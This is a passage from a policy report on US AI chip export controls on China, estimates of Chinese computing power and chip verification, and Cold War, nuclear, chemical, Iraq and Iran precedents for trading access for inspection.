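Smuggled memory could also help Huawei make more of its own chips, but probably not enough to catch up. Epoch AI considers a case in which smugglers bring in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible, and would still raise Huawei's output to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

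### How much a lead in chips is worth

The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. On December 3, 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Counting models that American companies have not released would also widen the gap. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), an earlier Rhodium study from August, rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but level with China in models.

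Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. One reason is smuggling. Another is that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, as DeepSeek did when it released a strong model more cheaply than its American competitors. The third is that countries gain from using AI as well as from having the best model, and smaller models are often good enough for that.

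DeepSeek is an imperfect example of better algorithms making up for fewer chips. Its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, was once one of only five Chinese companies with such a large stock of chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. American companies can use better algorithms too, so algorithmic progress shortens the time China needs to match a given American model but doesn't remove the American advantage.

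If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, and both countries have the same algorithms, a country with 1/*R* as much computing power for training is log *R* / log *g* years behind. The Institute for Progress says that *g* may be at least 10. At that rate, a gap of 5 to 1 in computing power gives a lead of about eight months, 12 to 1 about 13 months, and 17 to 1 about 15 months. McGuire's lead of 18 to 24 months would require a gap of between 32 to 1 and 100 to 1, well above any in Rhodium Group's scenarios. If efficiency improved only threefold each year, a gap of 17 to 1 would give a lead of about two and a half years.

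The calculation leaves out several things, including American laboratories' efforts to keep their best algorithms secret, which would lengthen the lead, and distillation (training on the outputs of American models), which would shorten it. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the lead in models depends as much on restricting access to American models as on restricting sales of American chips.

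A Chinese company can also match American models by putting a large share of its chips into a single training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect individual training runs less than they affect a country's whole AI industry. One impressive Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed.

Chinese companies can also publish a model's weights and reach more customers than their own chips could serve, because companies elsewhere can then run the model on American chips. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American strength in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a way to spread. Export controls on chips do nothing to stop this, so it supports Chatham House's third reason better than its second.

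A lead in chips could also become more valuable. Rhodium Group thinks the central question is what happens when AI systems can build their own successors without human help, which it calls full recursive self-improvement. Companies could then use additional chips to run more AI systems as researchers. If that gives the leader a decisive advantage, a lead that lasts only until 2028 might be enough. If the effects are gradual, Chinese laboratories would have time to follow. Huang and his allies expect gradual effects, while Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think the United States has a short time to use its lead.

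Chatham House would keep controls and add limits on the computing power used for training, restrictions on how people use the most powerful models, and checks on who rents access to them. Some of these measures also depend on governments knowing where the chips are.

### Whether the controls hastened self-reliance

Huang's side argues that tighter controls push China to build its own chips faster. Some evidence supports this. Chinese laboratories that cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and they find faults that Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's software considerably, though the process is at an early stage and laboratories choose Nvidia when they can.

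Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before US export controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and included semiconductors in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* dates Chinese chip production to years before the current AI boom, and Huawei released the first version of its software for Ascend chips in 2018. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes domestic computing power as a long-term aim of the Chinese government.

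Beijing's reluctance to let in the H20 and H200 when Washington offered them is more telling than any of these dates, because it suggests that American restrictions are not the main reason for China's policy of self-reliance. The Institute for Progress expected that H200 sales would add to China's total supply of computing power and do little to slow its efforts to replace foreign chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

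The controls may still have made Beijing pursue an existing goal more urgently. Four years of restrictions, and the earlier ones on Huawei, gave Chinese companies a strong reason to cooperate with a policy they might otherwise have evaded. A later offer of chips could not remove that reason, because Washington could withdraw the offer.

The answer also depends on the kind of control. Denying China finished chips gives Huawei more customers, while denying it memory and lithography machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. If Washington wanted only to delay self-reliance, it would sell chips and withhold the memory and machines needed to make them, which is roughly what it tried to do in January 2026. Beijing has preferred the opposite, keeping out American chips while asking for memory. So far the controls on memory and machines seem to have slowed production more than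 the extra customers have sped it up, because Huawei can't make enough chips for the customers it already has.

In Rhodium Group's scenarios, if Chinese production grows at the same speed under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a larger lead in 2030 than the transactional policy does. But if Huang's side is right, and strict enforcement produces fast growth while the transactional policy produces slow growth, the gap in 2030 is 5 to 1 under both. Strict enforcement would then have given Washington a larger lead for a few years and left China with an industry much less dependent on foreign suppliers.

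### Counting chips that China makes

Outsiders can roughly count China's chips as long as foreign companies make them. Nvidia reports its sales, customs offices record shipments, and investigators can ask a distributor what became of an order. Smuggling makes the count less accurate, but smuggled servers leave traces too, as the Taiwanese trade figures show.

Huawei's use of foreign suppliers has also made its own chips easier to count. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI based part of its estimate of Huawei's output on Chinese companies' stockpiles of foreign memory. It estimated smuggling from unexplained jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, a method it calls highly speculative.

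As CXMT and SMIC replace these suppliers, the records will be in China, so outsiders will have to estimate how many wafers the factories process, how many of the resulting chips work, and who gets them. On rented chips, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. But such a rule would not reveal anything about Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia.

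Satellite images can supply only some of the missing information. In the Horinger study, Cottier and Bye identified the cooling equipment on each roof, estimated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside used. Their 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a nearly fourfold range, even though they had examined the site building by building. The images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred that from estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. If sales estimates become less reliable, estimates like theirs will too.

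China's purchases of chipmaking machines will remain traceable for somewhat longer. Besi, the leading maker of one type of machine for stacking chips, reports its Chinese sales every quarter. China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But EV Group, whose machines matter more for Huawei's plans, is private and publishes no such figures. China's Naura also introduced a competing machine in March 2026.

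Outsiders may also become less able to tell how good Chinese models are. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects Chinese companies to stop making their most powerful models free to download. Foreign researchers could still test a model that a company offered over the internet, but not one it kept for itself or the armed forces.

American intelligence agencies surely know more than the public, but they would have trouble keeping their estimates accurate as production grew. If Huawei made 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030, the low end of Epoch AI's optimistic range, a 10 percent error would be 1.2 million. That is more than Huawei's output in 2026, and about as much computing power as Colossus 2 has now.

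If Washington waits for a stronger bargaining position, as McGuire recommends, it could therefore lose knowledge that it would need to check an agreement. Refusing to sell chips adds to this loss, because Chinese companies switch from chips that outsiders can count to ones they can't. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines reduce the loss by keeping Chinese production small.

China could restore much of the lost knowledge by letting inspectors register new chips at the factory. For chips made before inspections began, inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records and searches of data centers. According to estimates used by Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips, its two main earlier models, by the end of March 2026. An agreement reached soon would leave inspectors with a few million older chips to trace, while one reached in the 2030s might leave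 tens of millions.

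## Export restriction and inspection in Cold War, nuclear and chemical treaties

Governments have let inspectors into their factories while suppliers were restricting what those governments could buy. The Soviet Union admitted American inspectors in 1988, when the West was refusing to sell it advanced computers and machine tools. Many countries accept nuclear inspections partly so that they can import fuel and reactors. China lets international inspectors into its chemical plants, although a group of mostly Western suppliers still controls some of the chemicals and equipment it imports.

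### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950. By 1987 its members were the United States, 14 other NATO countries and Japan, and they used it to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls CoCom a "gentlemen's agreement." No treaty bound the members, decisions had to be unanimous, and each government enforced the embargo through its own laws. CoCom kept secret lists of nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods.

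CoCom's most notorious failure became public in 1987. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), a Soviet trade organization with KGB links bought four giant milling machines from Japan's Toshiba Machine in 1981. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, which let Soviet shipyards make smoother and quieter submarine propellers. CoCom barred the sale of tools with three or more independent axes, and Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that these had two. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computer controls and also misdescribed them. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four smaller machines disguised as drilling equipment. The eight machines cost about $28 million, while estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

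Lawyers Toshiba hired to investigate found that Toshiba Machine's top managers had knowingly approved the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Like the November 2026 rule on remote access, CoCom depended on what companies told their governments.

The affair made Washington more determined to keep the embargo. In a September 1987 statement (Reagan Library, 1987), the administration defended CoCom as protection for the West's technological edge in weapons. It opposed bills to punish the two companies and wanted its allies to pass stricter laws instead. On December 8 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Seven weeks later, as Moscow prepared to admit American inspectors under the treaty, the West tightened the embargo. CoCom's members agreed to spend more on enforcement and shorten their lists of controlled products, according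 to *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (Lachica and Browning, 1988). They would release some simpler computers but keep controls on powerful ones.

### How the missile treaty came about

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of these missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692, according to the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* page of the website Atomic Archive.

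The INF Treaty followed several years of American pressure. In December 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe starting in 1983 to counter a new Soviet missile, the SS-20, and offered to negotiate in the meantime. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, and formal talks did not resume until March 1985, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. In the year after the walkout, the Soviet Union started more than ten SS-20 bases, the most in any year since deployment began, according to an internal American history that Staples (1988) sent to other agencies in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*. The history attributes Moscow's eventual acceptance of the American terms mainly to "US persistence and Alliance solidarity".

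McGuire could cite this as a case in which pressure led a rival to refuse, build more weapons and then sign. But the American arms control agency, which wrote the history, had an interest in crediting its own government's policy. Gorbachev had also come to power in March 1985, and Soviet records described by the History News Network show that he made large concessions in 1987, including giving up a newly deployed missile, partly because he hoped for deep cuts in long-range weapons.

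The pressure on Moscow came from missiles that Washington had been offering to remove since 1981. By signing, Moscow got rid of the Pershing II missiles pointed at it from West Germany. McGuire's campaign includes no equivalent offer, because he does not say whether an agreement would end the chip controls. NATO did not offer to trade away the embargo, which is the closer parallel to those controls.

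### Inspectors at the factory gate

Washington had been proposing on-site inspections to Moscow for more than 30 years. Under the INF Treaty, Americans could visit only 130 specified sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and Soviet inspectors could visit only 31 in the United States and Western Europe. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 2019), a history written for the American inspection agency, teams of ten checked declared missiles against an exchanged list, watched crews destroy them, and returned to confirm that bases had closed.

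Inspection was harder at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, where a missile plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and they left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The second stage was 2.87 meters long in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25, so inspectors had to detect a 20-centimeter difference inside a closed container.

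The negotiators settled on portal monitoring. Up to 30 Americans could live outside the plant for as long as 13 years, patrolling the fence and checking any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20. They could X-ray the railcars and have a canister opened eight times a year, but they could not enter the plant. Soviet inspectors got a similar post outside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The United States had no missile that raised the same problem, and Harahan writes that it offered the Utah plant for the sake of reciprocity. Soviet officers therefore measured trucks at a private American company's site, which 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week.

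The arrangement survived a serious dispute. In March 1990 Soviet officials said they had not yet approved the X-ray machine, and three missiles left Votkinsk unscanned. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. A joint team spent five days at the plant, the Americans changed some procedures, and the machine was working by the end of the month.

Because inspectors watched only the gate, most of the plant's secrets stayed protected. A chip treaty could use the same method at factories, where inspectors could count finished chips on their way out and learn little about how they were made. The method would not work at data centers, because the forbidden activity happens inside and operators can send a trained model out over a cable.

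Inspections under the INF Treaty ended as scheduled in 2001, 13 years after it took effect. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and withdrew, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

### Whether the embargoed goods mattered

The missile talks and the embargo were largely separate. In April 1988, after the treaty was signed but before inspections began, Commerce Secretary William Verity led an American delegation to Moscow to discuss trade. A fact sheet in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Union (Joint Commercial Commission) (1)*, a folder of White House papers, says the delegation discussed no changes to technology controls and that "the matter did not even come up." Verity told Reagan that Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov had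 raised six subjects, including lower tariffs, joint ventures and membership of the world trade system. The embargo was not among the six. These papers give only the American account, but the treaty did not mention relief from the embargo either.

The embargo and the treaty were easier to keep separate because the embargo covered machine tools and computers, while the treaty covered finished missiles. The Soviet Union could destroy its SS-20s without first settling whether it could buy American computers. Both countries had to eliminate every missile the treaty covered, so the embargo did not make the treaty's limits unequal. American inspectors taking measurements at Votkinsk learned little that would help CoCom decide what to ban next.

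A pacing agreement would have none of these advantages, because inspectors would be counting the same chips that Washington was withholding.

Still, Moscow knew that the embargo was a hostile policy aimed at Soviet military strength, and it admitted inspectors in 1988 anyway. This weakens the general claim that a country will not accept inspection from a rival that denies it technology. It does not address the more specific fear that inspectors would help the rival deny technology more effectively.

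The Soviet Union gained security from the treaty but little visible relief from the embargo. CoCom cut its controls heavily in 1991 but kept a "core list" intended to preserve the gap between Western and Soviet weapons, according to govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). In December 1992 Russia and China were both still among CoCom's 24 forbidden destinations, according to Hansard (1992), the British parliamentary record. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994, nearly six years after American inspectors reached Votkinsk and more than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

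CoCom came close to exchanging access to technology for checks on its use, but with small countries that were leaving the Soviet bloc. The United States proposed easier licensing for governments that adopted safeguards against diversion, according to a statement in the George H.W. Bush Library. In May 1992 Hungary became the first country to leave the forbidden list, because of both its move to democracy and its safeguards on the use and transfer of technology, according to a second statement (George H.W. Bush Library, 1992). British officials had doubted that such checks would help and thought they would have to last for the lifetime of the equipment, according to the National Academies. Checks on an H200 would also have to last for its lifetime. Hungary, however, was becoming an ally and had no reason to demand inspections in return.

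### Inspection as the price of nuclear supplies

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, combines export restrictions with inspections. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. Article III requires these members to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which are accounting rules backed by inspections, on all their peaceful nuclear material. It also forbids all members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.

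Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. The treaty lets these five countries keep their weapons, though Article VI commits them to negotiate on disarmament. It does not require them to accept inspections, but all five later voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not specify the equipment that Article III covered. Exporters began meeting in 1971 under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. The Zangger Committee's "trigger list," published in 1974, named the items whose sale would require safeguards. The committee was filling in a detail of the treaty, and a buyer that accepted inspection could still expect to buy those items.

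India's nuclear test in May 1974 led suppliers to tighten export restrictions. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it took the plutonium from a reactor that the IAEA did not inspect. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. In 1975 seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, called for restraint in selling the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, even to buyers that had accepted inspection.

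The group tightened its rules again after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared sites. In 1992 the suppliers agreed to limit new nuclear sales to the five recognized nuclear powers and countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear material. India could no longer import a reactor by opening only that reactor to inspectors. The group also began to control dual-use goods, which affected treaty members that already accepted full inspection. The IAEA has since learned to check declarations against satellite images. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites this practice as a precedent for finding undeclared data centers.

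Iran and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement complained that they had accepted inspections in return for access to nuclear technology, and that a closed group of exporters had then added conditions that the treaty did not contain. They also objected that the nuclear powers were keeping their weapons and avoiding most inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that a chip agreement on the same model might attract similar criticism for unfairly dividing countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology from those that are not.

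The treaty survived these complaints. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But unequal treatment made some members less willing to accept more inspection. In 1997 the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Most members have accepted it, but Brazil has not, and its 2008 defense strategy ruled out further commitments until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Negotiators who planned to start with light monitoring of chips and add more later could meet the same resistance.

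### The exception for India

India never joined the treaty but eventually got much of what members had been promised. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to work toward civilian nuclear trade. India then separated its civilian program from its military one, offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, and repeated its pledge not to test. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the full-scope rule. India could now import uranium and reactors while keeping its weapons and barring inspectors from eight of its power reactors. Critics pointed out that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs.

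More than three decades of restriction had left India short of uranium and foreign technology but had not stopped it from building weapons. The waiver did bring inspectors into reactors that would otherwise have stayed closed to them, so offering access to foreign fuel and technology in exchange for partial inspection can work even after denial has failed. Other governments may also have learned from it that a country can get better terms by building the forbidden technology itself and waiting, which weakens the case that controls will make Beijing settle. But Washington sponsored the exception largely because it wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and it has no such reason to be generous to Beijing.

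The nuclear bargain is a poor model for two rivals monitoring each other. The inspectors worked for an international agency and mostly visited countries without nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union, both suppliers of nuclear technology, worked together to keep the bomb from other countries. That precedent supports Mallaby's hope that the United States and China could jointly restrict everyone else, but it is little evidence of whether either superpower would have opened its own weapons plants to the other.

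China joined the NPT in 1992 as one of the five recognized nuclear powers, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. But an American-led chip agreement on the same lines would treat China as a buyer that had to earn access. Chip suppliers would find it easier than nuclear suppliers to maintain such restrictions because there are fewer of them. According to the study that accepts the fairness criticism, each controlled dual-use nuclear good has between 6 and 59 makers, whereas many steps in chip production have between one and three. The small number of chip suppliers would also make China more vulnerable to a change in the rules after it had signed.

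### Chemical trade and the Australia Group

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, comes closer to mutual verification. It bans chemical weapons for every member, and the United States, Russia and China must all declare relevant factories and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The inspections cover ordinary industrial chemicals, since the ingredients of a nerve agent may also be used in pesticides, and an ingredient of mustard gas is used in ink.

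Countries were disputing trade controls before the Chemical Weapons Convention was finished. In 1985, after Iraq used imported materials to make chemical weapons for its war with Iran, a number of mostly Western governments formed the Australia Group to coordinate export licenses for chemicals that could be used in such weapons. Developing countries wanted the convention to end these controls. Article XI therefore bars members from keeping restrictions on chemical trade with one another that conflict with their obligations under the convention. In August 1992, as negotiations were ending, Australia's delegate said on the group's behalf that its members would review their controls "with the aim of removing" them for countries that fully complied. The delegate set no date and did not say who would judge compliance.

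The group kept its controls, and its members argue that licensing is consistent with Article XI because Article I forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons. Iran, Cuba and Pakistan have replied that countries which accept inspection should not also have to satisfy a private club of exporters. The two sides have repeated these arguments at the convention's review conferences without settling the dispute.

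The main critics of export licensing still joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. China, Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan had all ratified it by the end of 1997, and all of them accept inspections. India also joined the Australia Group in 2018. The convention now has 193 members, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Egypt, one of the few countries still outside, ties its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons rather than to export licenses.

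China's decision to ratify the convention in 1997 is especially relevant because it had a recent grievance against the United States. In the summer of 1993, a few months after China signed the convention, the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, which found none, but the United States refused to apologize. When China ratified, it declared that members must not abuse challenge inspections, which one member can demand at another's sites, to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. It also declared that the convention should become the legal basis for chemical trade among its members. China has since received hundreds of routine inspections.

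China benefited from joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Membership also protected China's trade, because members have been barred from selling certain chemicals to non-members since 2000. The prospect of this ban helped persuade the United States to join, as its chemical manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

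Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Beijing has accepted inspection of its dual-use chemical industry on equal terms with Washington, while the Australia Group's export controls, which it disliked, stayed in place. This is the best precedent for keeping some chip controls during an agreement. But the Australia Group mostly requires licenses and does not try to deny China a modern chemical industry, and China's is now the world's largest. Its controls also have the same purpose as the convention, to prevent chemical weapons. The United States restricts chips partly to stay ahead of China, a goal Beijing could not share. Controls aimed at smugglers, or at countries outside a pacing agreement, would fit the chemical precedent much better than controls aimed at China.

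Chemical plant inspections are also less intrusive than data center inspections would be. Even at plants handling the more dangerous industrial chemicals, a routine visit normally lasts no more than four days, and nobody installs a permanent device beside a company's most valuable secrets. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The major powers had also largely lost interest in chemical weapons, so giving them up was a smaller sacrifice than slowing AI would be. Even so, in 1998 Congress let the president refuse inspections that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

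## Access exchanged for inspection or restraint: Iraq, Iran and Chinese missile exports

The West kept its embargo on the Soviet Union after American inspectors reached Votkinsk, and the Australia Group kept its licensing rules after China admitted chemical weapons inspectors. But in three other cases since 1991, the United States or the UN Security Council offered to lift restrictions if a country disarmed or showed restraint. Iraq would be able to sell oil again, Iran would get relief from sanctions, and Chinese rocket companies would be allowed to launch American satellites. These are the closest precedents for offering Beijing chips in return for monitoring. Their record is poor, and cheating by the restricted country is only part of the reason.

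### Iraq and Resolution 687

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers, and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare them all. The IAEA and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the declared sites and any others UNSCOM chose, oversee the destruction of the weapons, and keep monitoring Iraq to prevent it from rearming.

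The resolution set different tests for lifting the two halves of the trade embargo. Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraqi exports, mostly oil, would have "no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a plan to compensate victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had met the weapons requirements. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on sales to Iraq every 60 days "in the light of the policies and practices" of its government, a phrase that could cover almost anything the government did.

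Saddam Hussein therefore had a fairly clear offer on oil, which paid for most of Iraq's imports. But the Council had to agree that Iraq had disarmed, so the United States or Britain could veto the finding however much the inspectors had destroyed. American officials soon implied that the United States would do so. In May 1991 Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, said that sanctions would stay while Saddam was in power. Albright (1997), in *Policy Speech on Iraq*, repeated the point as secretary of state, rejecting the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said that Iraq had to prove its "peaceful intentions" by complying with every Council resolution. She also said the evidence was overwhelming that Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful," though American policy might change if Iraq had a new government.

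Paragraph 21 gave Albright's position some support on sales to Iraq, but her position is hard to reconcile with paragraph 22, which made the oil ban depend only on weapons and compensation. Council members were already arguing about the two paragraphs in 1995. MERIP (1995), a Middle East research group, described Iraq as one of the places where Russia was trying to reassert itself as a world power.

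### What the inspectors found and missed

Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, told senators that getting sanctions lifted had been Saddam's top priority since 1991, PBS (2004) reported. Disarming would have gained Saddam nothing if sanctions were going to last as long as he did, but he could hope that Russia, France and China would weaken the embargo even if Washington never relented. Duelfer's team, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded that he sought relief "through the appearance of cooperation" while preserving the ability to rebuild his weapons.

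Saddam also obstructed the inspectors from the beginning. Duelfer (2010), a former deputy chief of UNSCOM, writes that Saddam handed over only the most obvious Scud missiles and chemical weapons. Within weeks, Iraq was keeping inspectors out of places known to contain weapons materials. Gates had already spoken by then, so we can't infer from this how Saddam would have treated an offer he believed.

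Even so, by 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, about 38,500 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and the IAEA had removed Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material. Inspectors learned from foreign suppliers' records that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. The next month, after the defection of Hussein Kamil, who had directed much of Iraq's concealment, Iraq disclosed that it had also put the agents into weapons. UNSCOM demolished the main biological weapons plant in 1996.

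But the inspectors could not establish what weapons Iraq had left, because it had secretly destroyed many in the summer of 1991 and kept poor records. They could not distinguish a missile that Iraq had blown up from one that it had hidden. In her 1997 speech, Albright said that UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, thought it highly likely that Iraq still had a working Scud force. After the invasion, Duelfer's team found no militarily significant stocks of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Iraq had mostly disarmed but had lied too often to be believed. Chinese and American companies could create the same problem with AI chips if, before an agreement began, they scrapped or resold older ones without recording the serial numbers.

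Iraq also had grounds for its complaint that the inspections served other purposes. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. By then the arrangement had collapsed. A February 1998 agreement on inspecting eight presidential sites had produced only a few months of cooperation. That October Congress made Saddam's removal American policy, and in December the inspectors left just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

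Duelfer's report suggested that Saddam would have tried to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. Demetrius Perricos, the chief UN weapons inspector in 2004, replied that the Security Council had never planned to leave Saddam unchecked, because open-ended monitoring would have followed the sanctions, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons*. The Council's resolutions did provide for this monitoring. But the monitors' job would have been harder without sanctions in place, because punishing Iraq for expelling them would have required a new Council vote, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

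Iraq had lost a war and accepted inspectors under threat of more bombing, so we can learn little from its case about how to win Beijing's consent. But the case does show that a government can weaken its own offer by announcing that it will keep the restrictions even if the other side complies. American officials would risk this if they promised Beijing relief from chip controls for good behavior while telling Congress that the controls were meant to keep China behind.

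### The Iran deal as an exchange

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a more careful bargain. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to cap uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, a level suited to power stations, for 15 years. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas, which meant giving up about 98 percent of its stock. For the first ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges. The IAEA would monitor uranium mills and centrifuge workshops as well as the enrichment plants, so a secret program would have needed its own ore and centrifuges. Iran would also apply the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

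Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. It shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of a heavy-water reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed these steps on January 16, 2016. The same day, the Security Council ended seven earlier resolutions, four of which had imposed sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). American and European sanctions relief also began that day.

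Iran could also import controlled nuclear and dual-use goods through a procurement channel. A government that wanted to permit a sale submitted a proposal, and the UN Security Council (2016) made the final decision after considering the recommendation of a commission of the deal's participants. Iran had a seat on the commission, whereas no Chinese official takes part in BIS's decisions on H200 licenses. The channel also simplified enforcement, because any controlled shipment that bypassed it was a violation, whatever the buyer said the goods were for. But sellers rarely used it. A United Nations (2022) report recorded no newly approved proposals since late June of that year. By then American sanctions had returned, and few companies would have risked their American business for an Iranian order.

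The deal's most unusual feature was snapback, a way to restore UN sanctions that Russia and China could not block. Normally the Security Council must vote to impose sanctions, and any permanent member can veto them. Under Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, a participant could report "significant non-performance" by Iran, and the Council would then vote on whether to *continue* sanctions relief. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions came back after 30 days, so one veto was enough to restore them. Iran's only comparable protection was a paragraph that it read as letting it stop complying if the other parties broke their commitments.

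### How the deal came apart

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal by memorandum in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. He objected that the deal's main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran was complying at the time and kept to the limits for another year while the remaining parties tried to make up for the lost trade. It began exceeding the limits in July 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

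In August 2020, Washington tried to trigger snapback even though it had left the deal. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it called the deal a "non-binding political arrangement" that it had been free to leave, but said Resolution 2231 still gave it a fixed right to trigger snapback. The other parties rejected this claim, the UN secretary-general declined to act on it, and the Biden administration withdrew it in 2021.

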